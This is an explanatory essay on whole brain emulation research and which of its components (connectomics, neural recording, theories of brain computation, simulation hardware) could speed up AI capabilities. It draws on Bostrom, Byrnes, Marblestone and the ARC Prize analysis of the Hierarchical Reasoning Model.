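# Which components of brain emulation research carry the most capabilities spillover

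## What does brain emulation research consist of, and how could it speed up AI?

Whole brain emulation (WBE), often called mind uploading in popular writing, is a proposed technology for modelling a particular brain on a computer closely enough that the model behaves as that brain would. No one has yet achieved it for a mammal. The standard technical account, *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), grew out of a two-day workshop in Oxford in May 2007, where specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning and computing discussed what the project would take. In the basic procedure it describes, researchers would scan one brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware.

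People who study the risks of advanced AI are interested in brain emulation for two opposed reasons. An emulated human would have human values and a familiar psychology, which might make it safer than an AI designed from scratch. But building one requires research into how brains work, which AI developers could also use. Capabilities spillover is progress in AI capabilities that comes from research done for another purpose, in this case emulation. Risk researchers worry most about spillover that leads to brain-inspired AI (called neuromorphic AI in older texts), which borrows mechanisms from the brain without copying any particular brain.

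Emulation research consists of very different activities, from slicing tissue to writing equations that describe learning, and there is little reason to expect them all to help AI developers equally.

### From a brain to a running model

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish emulating a system from simulating it. If a brain is in state x(t) at time t and receives inputs I, its next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), where f is the rule by which its state changes, and its behaviour is O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system, with its own state and rule F, simulates the brain if it starts from a matching state and gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states. A program trained on someone's letters to answer mail in their style would be a simulation at best, because its internal workings would not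 match those of the writer's brain.

This standard is too high if applied strictly. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so even tiny differences in starting state would make two copies drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model does something the original brain might have done.

Technicians first preserve a brain chemically and stain it. They then cut it into pieces because most high-resolution scanners cannot image a large volume at once. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres wide or less. Most participants in the 2007 workshop thought a scan would need a resolution of 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres, and in 2008 only electron microscopy appeared able to follow connections between neurons at that scale.

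Software then turns the images into a connectome, a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the synapses, the junctions where one neuron signals to another. The software corrects distortions, removes noise, fills in damaged or missing slices, follows each neuron's branches from one image to the next, and marks the synapses.

A connectome does not show how each neuron behaves. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists published a complete map of its nervous system in 1986. In 2008, Sandberg and Bostrom noted that researchers still lacked detailed measurements of those neurons' electrical behaviour, probably because such small cells are hard to study. To run a model, modellers need equations for how every neuron and synapse responds to input, and values for the quantities in those equations. If the model is to learn, they also need an account of plasticity, the lasting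 change in synapses and neurons with experience. A learning rule states how that change depends on activity.

Researchers don't yet know how much detail the equations must contain. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions. In an informal poll, the workshop participants mostly favoured levels four to six. Level four treats neurons as units that fire in spikes, level five adds the currents and ion channels in their membranes, and level six adds the concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters. Choosing any level assumes scale separation, meaning that finer detail affects the larger pattern only in ways that a simple summary can capture. For example, engineers can predict a laser's overall behaviour without following each atom. If the brain has no such separation, emulation is infeasible.

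Engineers must then run the model, which requires memory to hold it, processors to update it, and fast links between the processors. The model also needs a simulated or robotic body in some environment, because a brain deprived of input soon functions badly.

Researchers don't expect to go through these steps for the first time on a human. The 2008 roadmap sets intermediate goals, including partial brain emulation, which models only some part or aspect of a brain. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest the retina, a cluster of invertebrate neurons or a circuit in the visual cortex. Partial models matter for spillover because they would exist, and might be useful to others, long before a complete emulation.

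### Three requirements and four components

Sandberg and Bostrom group the components of brain emulation research under three requirements. Scanning covers the preparation, handling and imaging of tissue. Translation turns the images into a software model, and includes image processing and the mathematics of neurons. Simulation supplies the computing power, body and environment.

For judging spillover, translation is too broad a heading, because it puts software that traces nerve fibres together with theories of how synapses learn. Dividing the research into four components keeps these apart:

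- Scanning and connectomics runs from the preserved brain to the finished wiring diagram, so it takes in the image-processing half of translation.
- Neural recording measures the activity of living neurons over time, electrically or optically. It serves translation by supplying values for the equations and a record against which modellers can check the results.
- The computational theory of neural function also serves translation. It is an account of what a brain circuit computes and by what algorithm, including how it learns.
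- Simulation engineering consists of the software and hardware that run models of many neurons and synapses.

The roadmap has no separate heading for recording. Sandberg and Bostrom hoped that researchers might infer much of a neuron's behaviour from its appearance in a scan, which would reduce the amount of recording an emulation needs. They considered how much could be inferred this way to be one of the main uncertainties.

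Sandberg and Bostrom also hoped that emulation would need little theory. They hypothesized that builders need a database of the brain's low-level parts and the local rules by which those parts change, but need not understand how the whole produces intelligence. This matters for spillover because an AI developer can do more with an explanation of intelligence than with a list of parts. But Sandberg and Bostrom also write that emulation cannot succeed without some functional understanding, though it can be far from complete. Researchers need models to tell which data are relevant, and some grasp of higher-level brain function to test whether a simulation is right.

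### How the research could reach AI developers

Brain emulation research could speed up AI most directly by producing ideas about algorithms. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that an efficient simulation of the cortex's small circuits and their learning rules might serve as a general learning system. The developer would not need the rest of the brain or the person's memories. They also thought that a high-level understanding of the brain, if achieved, could probably be used to produce AI.

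Brain recordings can help AI developers even if nobody understands them. For example, a laboratory could record thousands of neurons in a mouse while it watches films. An AI developer could then train an artificial network both to identify the objects in the films and to predict the recorded activity, hoping that the network would learn some of how the mouse processes what it sees without anyone having to describe it.

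Brain emulation research could also speed up AI in a third way, through the tools it produces. The 2008 roadmap describes reprogrammable chips that ran a detailed model of a motor neuron about ten times faster than ordinary software. If engineers built on this work to make chips for very large networks of simulated neurons, those chips might also suit artificial neural networks.

Emulation research can also speed up AI by training people and by giving investors confidence. A doctoral student who spends five years on cortical learning rules acquires skills that an AI company may want. A demonstration can persuade investors without teaching them anything technical. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that large companies would probably invest in emulation only after solid demonstrations of its key technologies. A working model of a patch of visual cortex might likewise persuade an AI company to fund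 work on imitating the cortex. Keeping the technical details secret gives little protection against this, because the news that a method works can be enough to attract investment.

### Bostrom's coupling argument

Nick Bostrom based a strategic argument on the possibility of spillover in chapter 14 of his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He used the term "technology coupling" for cases where advancing one technology predictably advances another, and he thought emulation and brain-inspired AI were coupled in this way. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, the core of the argument is that people who try to build an emulation may get brain-inspired AI instead.

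The argument depends on useful partial results arriving before a faithful emulation does. A faithful emulation needs every step of the pipeline to work across a whole brain. Brain-inspired AI needs only some of what researchers learn along the way, and its builders can fill the gaps with ordinary engineering. Bostrom described this sequence in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, also from 2014. He expected the technology to produce a cruder emulation, with a distorted, roughly human mind, before it could copy a person faithfully. Even before that, he wrote, the efforts "would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI".

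Bostrom ranked AI based loosely on the brain as less safe than either emulation or AI built from the ground up, according to Daniel Eth (2017), who compared the three. Brain-inspired AI would be messier than a system designed from scratch, whose makers could try to keep it understandable. It also wouldn't start as a copy of a human being, which is the main attraction of an emulation.

Bostrom was also unsure how much safer emulations would be. *Superintelligence 27* lists the supposed advantages and his doubts about each. People understand how human minds perform, but they know much less about how modified emulations would. Emulations might inherit human values, but a copy good enough to do useful work could be too crude to preserve them, and many humans are not very nice anyway. A world of emulations might change more slowly than one with other machine intelligence. That could leave more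 time to keep control, but it could also leave power divided among many competing groups, which Bostrom considered dangerous. Emulations might also build other kinds of AI, so humanity would face a second risky transition after surviving the first.

The structure of the argument fits in one inequality. Let V_E be the chance that things go well if emulation comes first, V_S the chance if AI designed from scratch does, and V_B the chance if brain-inspired AI does, with V_B the lowest and V_E the highest. Suppose that without a push for emulation, AI from scratch would come first, and that a push leads to brain-inspired AI with probability p and to emulation otherwise. The push then improves the odds only if

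p < (V_E − V_S) / (V_E − V_B).

This simplification leaves out timing, which has been central to much of the debate, and the possibility that the push changes nothing. But it does show why Bostrom's doubts about emulation matter to the argument about coupling, because the lower V_E is, the less spillover a supporter of emulation research can accept.

### The 2011 workshop

Three years before Bostrom's book, a two-day workshop pooled expert opinion on the question. The workshop followed the 2011 Singularity Summit run by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which published a short report on it. According to the conclusion quoted in a LessWrong discussion of the report, *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress toward a positive Singularity?*, the group's best guess was that humanity should not accelerate technology related to emulation.

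Timing was the deciding factor. Participants thought emulation work would, if anything, bring machine superintelligence sooner, and that an earlier arrival would make what they called a win less likely. The report acknowledged many shortcomings in how it gathered the experts' views, so its conclusion deserves modest weight.

It also gave a roughly 14 percent chance that things would go well if AI built from scratch came first. Using that figure for V_S and invented values of 30 percent for V_E and 10 percent for V_B, the inequality allows a push for emulation as long as p is below 80 percent. If V_E is 20 percent instead, the limit drops to 60 percent. These calculations don't estimate the real odds, but someone who accepts the workshop's low estimate for AI built from scratch can tolerate a lot of spillover and still favour emulation, provided that timing does not count heavily against it.

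According to the forum discussion, the workshop report said that brain-inspired AI would probably come before emulation. One commenter questioned this. He agreed that simulated neurons will certainly exist before simulated brains, but said that having neurons is a long way from knowing how to assemble them into a mind, just as having transistors is a long way from having AI. Another commenter replied that evolution had already shaped neurons for building intelligence, that the brain is a worked example of how to put them together, and that some of its subsystems are simple enough to simulate early. This makes it plausible that simulated parts of the brain will be useful before a whole emulation is, but it doesn't show that those parts would add up to a general intelligence or beat whatever AI developers had built by other means.

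*Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (Salamon, 2011) reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 summit, the vast majority of whom believed that emulation would offer a safer route to artificial general intelligence. This is compatible with the result from two years later, because a person can believe that an emulation would be safer than other AI and still expect that trying to build one would produce something else first.

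Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) describes earlier concerns that the neuroscience behind emulation might advance AI without helping safety, and says that no consensus had developed. It adds that many people had by then come to expect advanced AI sooner than before.

### Three tests for each component

Bostrom's argument and the workshop's recommendation both concern whether to promote emulation research more or less as a whole. One of the LessWrong commenters, who admitted to knowing little about the field, guessed that it offered plenty of research that would contribute little to brain-inspired AI. If he was right, p differs from one component to another, and a funder could practise differential technological development (speeding up safer technologies relative to dangerous ones) within emulation research itself.

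Whether he was right depends on what new information each component gives an AI developer, how directly the developer could use it, and whether the developer would have had it anyway.

Emulation research produces so much data that it is easy to overestimate how much new information it gives AI developers. A scan can take up a huge amount of storage without showing what any circuit computes. A learning rule that fits on one line might help AI development more than the whole scan.

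A finding is more direct the less work it takes to turn it into a better AI system. An algorithm that a programmer can write into existing training software needs little further work. A table of ion-channel densities needs much more, because someone would first have to work out which densities matter to computation and which only keep the cell alive.

Sandberg and Bostrom's classification of technologies by what drives their development helps answer the last question, which is about cause. Mass-market demand funds faster computers, and demand for games and virtual reality funds simulated environments, whether or not anyone wants to emulate a brain. Microscopy, image processing and computational neuroscience depend on research budgets and niche uses. A few technologies have little support outside emulation, including the physical handling of many tissue blocks, very high-volume scanning, and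 the automatic identification of cell types and synapses. Emulation funding makes the most difference to this last group, but automated handling of brain tissue does not improve language models.

A component therefore carries much spillover only if it does well on all three questions. Information adds almost nothing if AI companies cannot use it or would have found it themselves a month later. The question about cause covers two possibilities that are easy to confuse: an AI company might reach the same result through its own experiments, or other neuroscientists might publish it using medical research funding. In either case, the funder of emulation research is responsible only for how much sooner the result arrived, which can still matter in a fast-moving field.

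## How much could theories of brain computation speed up AI?

Most people who have written about spillover worry more about computational theory than about any other component of emulation research. A scan captures one brain, and a recording describes one animal over a few hours, but a theory can be used without any brain data. Once a neuroscientist has written down a circuit's learning rule, a programmer can implement it on the graphics chips that AI companies already own and train the resulting system on text or video.

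In *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering*, Steven Byrnes, a former physicist who now works on AI safety, imagines a computer file that perfectly simulates one smart and kind adult but that nobody can interpret. Its owner can only run it, because changing random bits mostly breaks it. An AI company could put such a mind to work, but would learn little about how to build a better one. If the company instead had an explicit description of the brain's algorithm, it could enlarge the network, change the training data, drop the parts that don't help, and combine the rest with existing methods.

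The ranking depends on what the theory explains. A theory of how the brain learns and a theory of why people feel hunger or shame would both count as computational theory, but one might be much more useful to an AI developer than the other.

### Learning algorithms and steering circuits

In Byrnes's view, the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum run large-scale learning algorithms, which build up knowledge and skill from experience. The hypothalamus and brainstem mostly don't run such algorithms. They contain what he calls steering circuits, which compute innate drives and rewards. These circuits make pain unpleasant and eating pleasant to a hungry person, and they produce the social instincts on which he thinks friendship and morality depend.

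Byrnes thinks the learning algorithms explain more or less all of human intelligence, and he expects people to start building superhuman AI almost as soon as researchers understand them. Understanding the steering circuits would mainly help developers give an AI particular motives, so he hopes neuroscientists will explain those circuits first and the cortex much later. If they explain the cortex first, developers will have algorithms capable of general intelligence but won't know how to make them compassionate, even if they want to.

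Byrnes fears that neuroscience will explain the brain's learning algorithms before its steering circuits, and he thinks it is heading that way. He says that nearly all the best researchers with a talent for algorithms study the cortex, striatum and cerebellum. When they study reward, they ask how a reward signal changes what an animal has learned, and seldom how the brain calculated the reward. He also thinks the cortex is the easier target, because it seems to run much the same algorithm throughout, so one explanation could cover a large area. The steering circuits consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons with separate jobs, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes estimates that laboratories carefully characterise about ten of these groups a year, a rate at which the full set would take centuries.

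Byrnes has a theory of how the two parts of the brain work together. Adam Marblestone, who runs Convergent Research and used to work on Google DeepMind's neuroscience team, explained it to Dwarkesh Patel in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*, using the example of a spider. The steering circuits have their own crude visual system, which can detect a small, dark object moving fast towards the body. When it does, the person flinches and the brain registers a negative reward.

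This innate circuit doesn't encode the concept of a spider. But part of the amygdala receives signals from the cortex, which holds a rich model of the world, and learns to predict flinches a moment in advance. Cortical neurons that represent spiders help it make these predictions. Once the amygdala has learned to use them, the words "there's a spider on your back" can set off the innate response, although people never evolved a circuit for recognising that sentence. Marblestone thinks the same mechanism could explain how people come to care about the good opinion of a respected scientist, even though their genes don't specify what a scientist is.

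Marblestone calls this account very speculative. If it is right, it also makes Byrnes's division less clear, because the predictors in the amygdala learn. A full theory of human drives would have to explain how learned concepts become attached to innate rewards, so it would partly be about learning.

### What it takes to understand a brain region

According to Byrnes, researchers need four things to understand a brain region well enough to simulate it. They need observations that limit the possible answers, such as wiring diagrams, recordings and the effects of injuries. They also need an idea of what the region is for, a candidate algorithm that could plausibly do that job, and enough hours of skilled work to fit the other three together.

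The flinch predictor is an example. Suppose a wiring diagram shows that certain neurons in the amygdala receive input from the cortex and connect to a group of cells in the hypothalamus, and recordings show that the amygdala neurons fire just before a flinch. Many mechanisms would fit these facts. If a researcher supposes that the neurons exist to forecast flinches, she can look for a learning rule that corrects the forecast after each mistake, then check the data for a signal in the circuit that could carry the correction.

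The purpose and the candidate algorithm are both theory, so if Byrnes is right that simulation requires them, Sandberg and Bostrom were too optimistic in hoping that emulation would need little theory. Byrnes argues that a neuron contains far too much molecular detail to copy, so a modeller has to know which details matter. He compares copying all of it to simulating a computer chip transistor by transistor. He says even the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game Pong that way in real time, whereas a programmer who understands its logic can write a version that runs on almost anything.

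Byrnes therefore concludes that researchers who know enough to emulate a brain already know enough to build brain-inspired AI. As in Bostrom's coupling argument, the AI would probably be finished first, because its builders can fill any gaps with artificial components. Byrnes adds that the best way to run the brain's algorithm on a chip might differ from how neurons run it. An AI developer would use the better method, but to do the same, an emulation team would have to convert the person's memories into a new format and might lose some of them.

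A theory of how the brain learns is what emulation most lacks and what AI developers would most like to have. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo, sorts the unknowns by timescale. Neuroscientists have good equations for how a neuron responds to its inputs within milliseconds. They know less about how synapses strengthen and weaken over minutes and hours, and less still about how neurons form and remove synapses over days and weeks. Most demonstrations of brain emulation leave out these slower changes, so the resulting models can process information for a short time but cannot learn.

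Existing models of plasticity reproduce what happens when experimenters stimulate neurons in standard ways, but no one knows whether they hold for natural patterns of activity. The necessary data are hard to get because imaging a synapse in enough detail destroys the tissue, so researchers can't watch the same synapse change. They can repeatedly measure neurons in a dish, but a dish may not reproduce the conditions in a brain.

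The memo proposes building a large table of measurements instead. Each entry would record how a neuron of a given type and state changed after receiving particular inputs. The memo estimates that one million measurements would cost about $100 million and 100 million measurements would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, but it does not specify how many would be needed.

An AI company could do little with such a table directly, but it could make a theory of learning easier to find. A researcher could use the table to simulate a patch of cortex that learns, remove one detail at a time, and see when the learning fails. That would be much quicker than altering living tissue. Even a project that set out to avoid theory could therefore produce it.

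### What brains still do differently

A theory of the cortex can speed up AI only if it contains something that AI developers lack. People who expect a lot from such a theory usually point out that brains learn continuously, learn from few examples and use little power.

Continuous learning is the ability closest to what plasticity researchers study. The 2026 memo notes that artificial networks have separate phases for training and use, while brains do not. Companies usually fix a language model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, before they release it. The model can still use whatever is in its prompt, and developers can let it keep notes or retrain it from time to time, but its weights do not change as it works, as a person's synapses do with experience. A learning rule that allowed safe and cheap updating during use could be very valuable, depending on how well long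 prompts and stored notes already serve the same purpose. AI companies can improve those without neuroscience.

Learning from few examples is harder to assess, because the gap between AI and people has changed. Patel complained to Marblestone that AI companies use far more data than any person encounters and still get only a fraction of human ability. Puzzle sets such as ARC-AGI-1, from 2019, test whether a solver can learn a new rule from a few examples. Each puzzle shows two or three pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Leading general-purpose models now solve nearly all of ARC-AGI-1, but they do so after training on far more other material than a child needs.

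Marblestone mentioned several ideas about how brains manage with less training. Each part of the cortex might learn to predict any of its inputs from any of the others, while a language model is trained mainly to predict the next word. Brains might also have useful assumptions built in. Astera, the organisation that employs Byrnes, has started a project based on the neuroscientist Doris Tsao's ideas for vision systems. These systems would need less training because they would assume from the start that objects have surfaces and can hide one another. Marblestone also recalled that another researcher, Joel Dapello, improved some aspects of an ordinary image-recognition network's performance by putting a model of the early visual cortex in front of the network.

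Nobody knows which of these ideas describes the brain correctly, but AI developers don't need to wait for an answer. When Patel asked whether developers could get the cortex's flexible prediction simply by hiding different parts of the input during training, Marblestone replied that this might be the way. A laboratory can try that next week. Neuroscience can save time by suggesting what to try, but developers would still have to run their own experiments to find out whether it worked.

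The brain's low power consumption is a weaker reason to expect spillover from theory. A human brain uses about 20 watts, while a single data-centre graphics chip uses several hundred. This comparison somewhat overstates the brain's advantage, because one chip can serve many users at once. More importantly, much of the brain's efficiency comes from its physical construction. Neurons store and process information in the same place, and they use most of their energy only when they signal. An algorithm taken from the brain and run on ordinary chips would lose much of this advantage.

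The last decade's record also counts against the usual ranking. Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist who believes his field can still help AI, told Middlebrooks (2024) that the transformers behind today's language models are "almost a counter-example to the successes of NeuroAI". They have very little in common with anything he expects to find in a brain. The 2026 memo calls neuroscience's contribution to the last five years of AI progress negligible.

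Byrnes could accept all this and still rank theory highest. In 2023, he expected language models and their successors to stall before they could transform the world, so that AI would eventually need learning algorithms like those of the cortex. He thought that if he was wrong, language models would reach superhuman ability so soon that no other line of research would matter. On this view, cortical theory carries a great deal of spillover only if language models stall. Their rapid progress since 2023 has made a stall look less likely but hasn't ruled it out.

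### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

In June 2025, a group led by the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence published a small AI system that seemed to show that brain theory can help improve AI. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) bases the system's design on three features of the brain: higher areas of the cortex integrate information over longer periods than lower ones, different areas work at different speeds, and feedback connections let the brain refine a result repeatedly.

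The model (HRM for short) has a fast module L and a slow module H, each with an internal state that the model updates as it works. At step i, the fast module computes its new state from its previous state, the slow module's state and the puzzle x:

z_L(i) = f_L(z_L(i−1), z_H(i−1), x).

The slow module's state stays the same for T steps. It then takes in the fast module's result:

z_H(i) = f_H(z_H(i−1), z_L(i)).

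After N such cycles, or N × T steps, the model reads its answer from the slow state. Recurrent networks, which apply the same operation repeatedly, tend to settle into a stable state early, after which further steps change nothing. Wang and colleagues wanted to solve this problem. In their model, each update of the slow module gives the fast module a new starting point, so useful computation can continue for longer.

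An outer loop surrounds both modules. After each full pass, the model can feed its internal state back in and try to improve its answer, and a learned signal determines when it stops. Training also updates the weights after every pass. Wang and colleagues liken these repeated updates to neural rhythms that control when learning occurs, and the stopping signal to the way people switch between quick and deliberate thinking.

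"Hierarchical Reasoning Model" reported that a model with 27 million parameters, trained on about 1,000 examples, scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1. OpenAI's much larger o3-mini-high had scored 34.5 percent, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 21.2 percent. The model also solved almost all of a set of very hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes on which the larger models failed completely.

The figure of 27 million parameters leaves out the table that stores the labels the model learns, one for every puzzle and every altered copy of a puzzle. Neri, Gaeta and colleagues (2026), in *Nested Shared-Operator Recursion on ARC-AGI-1*, count about 449 million more parameters in that table.

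Wang and colleagues also looked for a resemblance to a real brain. They used the participation ratio, which measures how many dimensions a network's activity effectively occupies:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²,

where each λ is the variance of the activity along one independent direction. If the activity varies equally along ten directions, the ratio is 10, and if it varies along only one, the ratio is 1. After training, the slow module had a ratio of about 90 and the fast module about 30. Before training, both had been close to 41. In the mouse cortex, higher areas also have larger ratios than lower ones, by a factor of about 2.25, compared with about 3 in the model. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is correlational. It doesn't show that the hierarchy is what makes the model good at puzzles.

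ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested this more directly in August 2025. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports that the model scored 32 percent on 100 hidden ARC-AGI-1 puzzles. ARC Prize considered this impressive for such a small system and found no sign that its makers had merely fitted it to the public puzzles. The model scored 2 percent on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set.

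ARC Prize then tested how much individual parts of the system contributed. Wang and colleagues had reported that their design more than doubled a plain transformer's ARC score, but they had added the hierarchy and the stopping mechanism together. ARC Prize replaced only the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about five percentage points of the original system's score. With a single pass through the outer loop, the two did equally well.

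The outer loop made a much larger difference. Allowing one round of refinement raised the score by 13 points, and going from one pass to eight doubled it. Most of the benefit came from refinement during training. A model trained with many passes scored over 15 points higher than one trained with a single pass, even when both had only one pass to answer.

AI developers already had the part of the model that mattered most, the outer loop. ARC Prize points out that it resembles the Universal Transformer, an existing AI design that also refines its output repeatedly and learns when to stop. A defender of the model could still give the brain some credit, because feedback is one of the brain features that Wang and colleagues cite.

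The result is also weaker evidence of learning from few examples than it first seemed. ARC Prize retrained the model using only the example pairs from the 400 puzzles on which it would be tested, without the other 560 puzzles in the original training set. The score fell from 41 to 31 percent, so most of the performance came from training on worked examples of the puzzles it was tested on. Because the model relies on learned puzzle labels, it can't attempt a puzzle that was absent from its training.

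Later work reduced the role of the hierarchy further. The Tiny Recursive Model, which Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau developed from HRM, uses one small network to improve both its internal working state and its proposed answer in up to 16 rounds. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that it scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2 with only 7 million parameters. *Universal Reasoning Model* (2025) suggests that recurrence, more than explicit hierarchy, may explain most of HRM's gains.

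The hierarchy may still contribute something, but extra computation could account for some of HRM's five-point lead over the transformer. As Neri and colleagues note, ARC Prize gave the two models the same number of parameters but not the same amount of computation, and HRM used more. Neri and colleagues tried adding a level between the fast and slow states in HRM, the Tiny Recursive Model and a third design. They found no consistent benefit, even though the altered HRM applied its lower module 24 times per pass, compared with four in the original. But they trained on a single graphics chip, far below the published training budgets, and every version solved almost no puzzles, so they might have missed a real benefit.

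HRM gave loose analogies with the brain a fair test, and they added little. It doesn't test Byrnes's claim well, because Wang and colleagues had no verified account of how the cortex learns. They took some general facts about timing and hierarchy and built both modules from standard transformer components. An accurate learning rule might do much better. HRM does confirm that brain theory is easy to use, since nine people turned a few principles into working code without training on any brain data. It also shows why a claim of brain inspiration is weak evidence of spillover until someone has removed the inspired part and measured how much performance drops.

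### Do theories of drives carry little spillover?

If Byrnes's division is right, neuroscientists could study the steering circuits and learn how to give AI good motives without revealing much about how to make it intelligent. His argument draws on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to obtain more of a numerical reward. Byrnes separates the question of what the reward should be from that of how to build a system good at getting it. He thinks developers can build powerful AI almost without answering the first question, and that answering it usually doesn't even help them do so. As evidence, he points out that practically everyone in the field ignores that question.

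Byrnes also argues that this neglect is a reason to fund the work. Companies will improve their learning methods whatever safety researchers do, but nobody may ever learn how to give an AI good motives unless someone deliberately tries to find out. He criticises safety researchers who publish a finding because alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its makers intend) requires it, without asking whether powerful AI requires it too. If it does, somebody was bound to discover it before powerful AI arrived, and publishing it early only shortens the time to prepare.

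Emulation also depends on the steering circuits. An emulation with an accurate cortex and the wrong innate drives might be as clever as the original person but lack whatever made that person safe. Losing that safety would remove most of the reason to prefer emulation to other AI.

One opponent of emulation research replied to Byrnes that work on rewards is probably safe because it avoids the core of how intelligence works, but that it will fail for the same reason. A highly intelligent system may examine and change its own goals, so its makers need to know which goals would survive. The critic calls this the problem of reflective stability and doubts that anyone can solve it without studying that core.

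Byrnes thinks this requirement is too strict, because each generation leaves the world to the next without proving that its successors' values will stay fixed. He would count an AI with a good disposition as a success even if nobody could predict its decisions. The critic answered that future people will share our values because they are human, but that someone who designs a mind from scratch has no such assurance and must first understand what values are.

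The critic is right on one point: a human child inherits the entire system that produces human values, while an AI developer would have to identify the relevant parts and copy them. A funder who accepts this objection should expect less benefit from studying drives but no more spillover, because the objection doesn't show that a theory of drives would speed up AI. The critic more or less grants that it wouldn't.

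Marblestone's views give more reason to worry about spillover. He suspects that AI researchers have paid too little attention to loss functions, the formulas that define what counts as an error during training. Researchers usually choose simple ones, such as a measure of how badly the network predicted the next word. His hunch is that evolution produced many complicated ones, which apply to different brain areas and switch on at different stages of development. Together they would act as a curriculum, determining what each area learns and when. This could partly explain why people can learn so much from so little data.

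If he is right, some knowledge of the steering circuits would be what AI developers need. Marblestone also admires Byrnes's theory of how those circuits work. The two draw on much the same account of the brain, Byrnes to find out how to make an AI kind and Marblestone to find out how the brain learns efficiently.

Both could be right about different drives. The circuits behind compassion or guilt affect how a person treats others, and an AI company could train a capable programming assistant without knowing anything about them. The circuits that make infants attend to faces and speech, or explore unfamiliar objects, affect what they learn and how quickly. A developer might be able to use knowledge of these circuits to train a model with less data. A "theory of drives" can include either kind of circuit, so the spillover from a project depends on which circuits it studies.

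It is harder to judge how much AI would gain from a theory of the mechanism that connects learned concepts to innate rewards. AI developers already use something similar in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second network learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and its predictions serve as the reward. Like the flinch predictor, this network extends a limited set of judgements to new situations. Developers used the method to make language models follow people's wishes, and it also made the models far more useful. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* lists it among the major innovations in deep learning. A better understanding of how the brain attaches rewards to abstract ideas could likewise help a developer train an AI towards any goal that is hard to specify, good or bad. However, the memo finds no meaningful contribution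 from neuroscience to the existing method, so AI companies might also make the next improvement on their own.

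## What can AI developers learn from a wiring diagram?

Byrnes hopes neuroscientists will explain the steering circuits before the cortex, and he thinks better connectomics would help them do it. He also thinks more wiring diagrams would give AI developers very little insight into how the cortex learns. Emulation needs connectomics anyway, and if he is right on both points, that work would bring a lot of safety benefit and little capabilities spillover.

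In *From Pixels to Minds* (2026), Viren Jain, who leads Google's connectomics team, and Jeff Lichtman, who maps brains at Harvard, predict that detailed circuit diagrams will inspire new AI architectures and algorithms, including some that need less energy and data.

### What a connectome contains and lacks

At its simplest, a connectome is a table with a row and a column for every neuron, in which each entry gives the number of synapses from one neuron to another. Maps made with electron microscopes also show the shape of every cell, the size of each synapse and its position on the neuron. Larger synapses in the mouse cortex tend to be stronger. Researchers can usually also tell excitatory neurons, which make other neurons more likely to fire, from inhibitory ones, which make them less likely to.

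The tissue is dead, so the map contains no activity. It also captures each synapse at a single moment, so it doesn't show how the synapse reached its size. Jain and Lichtman add that ordinary maps leave out most of the brain's chemistry. These maps don't show which receptors a synapse uses or which ion channels determine how readily a neuron fires. They also don't show the action of neuromodulators, chemicals such as dopamine and serotonin that can change how a whole circuit behaves without changing its visible structure.

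Biologists hoped to combine the wiring, genes and behaviour of the worm *C. elegans* in a single explanation. Jain and Lichtman write that biologists have not managed this, even for such a small nervous system.

### Byrnes's comparison with trained weights

Byrnes compares the cortex to an artificial network that has finished training. During training, a program repeatedly adjusts each weight w by a small amount:

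w_new = w_old − η × ∂L/∂w.

L is the loss, or measure of error. The term ∂L/∂w is the rate at which the loss rises as the weight increases, and η sets the size of the step. When training ends, the company saves the final weights in a file. A thief who copied that file could run the model, but the file wouldn't contain the loss formula, the training data or the program that adjusted the weights.

Byrnes sees a map of the cortex as mostly a file of trained weights. The sizes of a mouse's synapses depend largely on what the mouse has seen and done, so the map records what one animal learned and gives only indirect evidence of how it learned. Byrnes thinks an AI developer would gain much more from knowing how an animal works out something new, because language models are already extremely good at applying existing knowledge.

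He thinks the steering circuits are different, because their wiring is closer to a design than to a record of experience. Researchers have to map these circuits one by one, and they have mostly done so for medical reasons. For example, the hunger circuits are well studied because they are relevant to obesity.

Byrnes thinks cheap and plentiful maps would show which neglected cell groups deserve careful experiments. A map alone wouldn't identify the source of compassion, because researchers would still need a theory of what to look for.

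Unlike a weights file, which is enough to run a model, a connectome isn't enough on its own to run a brain.

A weights file reveals a good deal about a network's architecture. An engineer can see how many layers there are and how large each one is, then build an untrained network of the same design and train it on different data. This can be very valuable, since the transformer was itself an advance in architecture. A connectome, or wiring diagram, similarly shows which types of cell connect to which, where feedback arrives and how sparse the connections are. Genes set much of this plan, so it doesn't only reflect one mouse's experience.

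A connectome may even show part of the training process, because a brain's machinery for changing synapses is in the same tissue as the synapses, whereas a computer can store its training program separately from the weights. If some neurons deliver a teaching signal, their axons will appear in the map. Around 1970, theorists proposed such a signal based on the anatomy of the cerebellum. Each Purkinje cell, a large neuron there, receives input from a great many thin fibres but usually from just one thick climbing fibre, which wraps around it. The theorists suggested that the climbing fibre signals which of the cell's other synapses should change.

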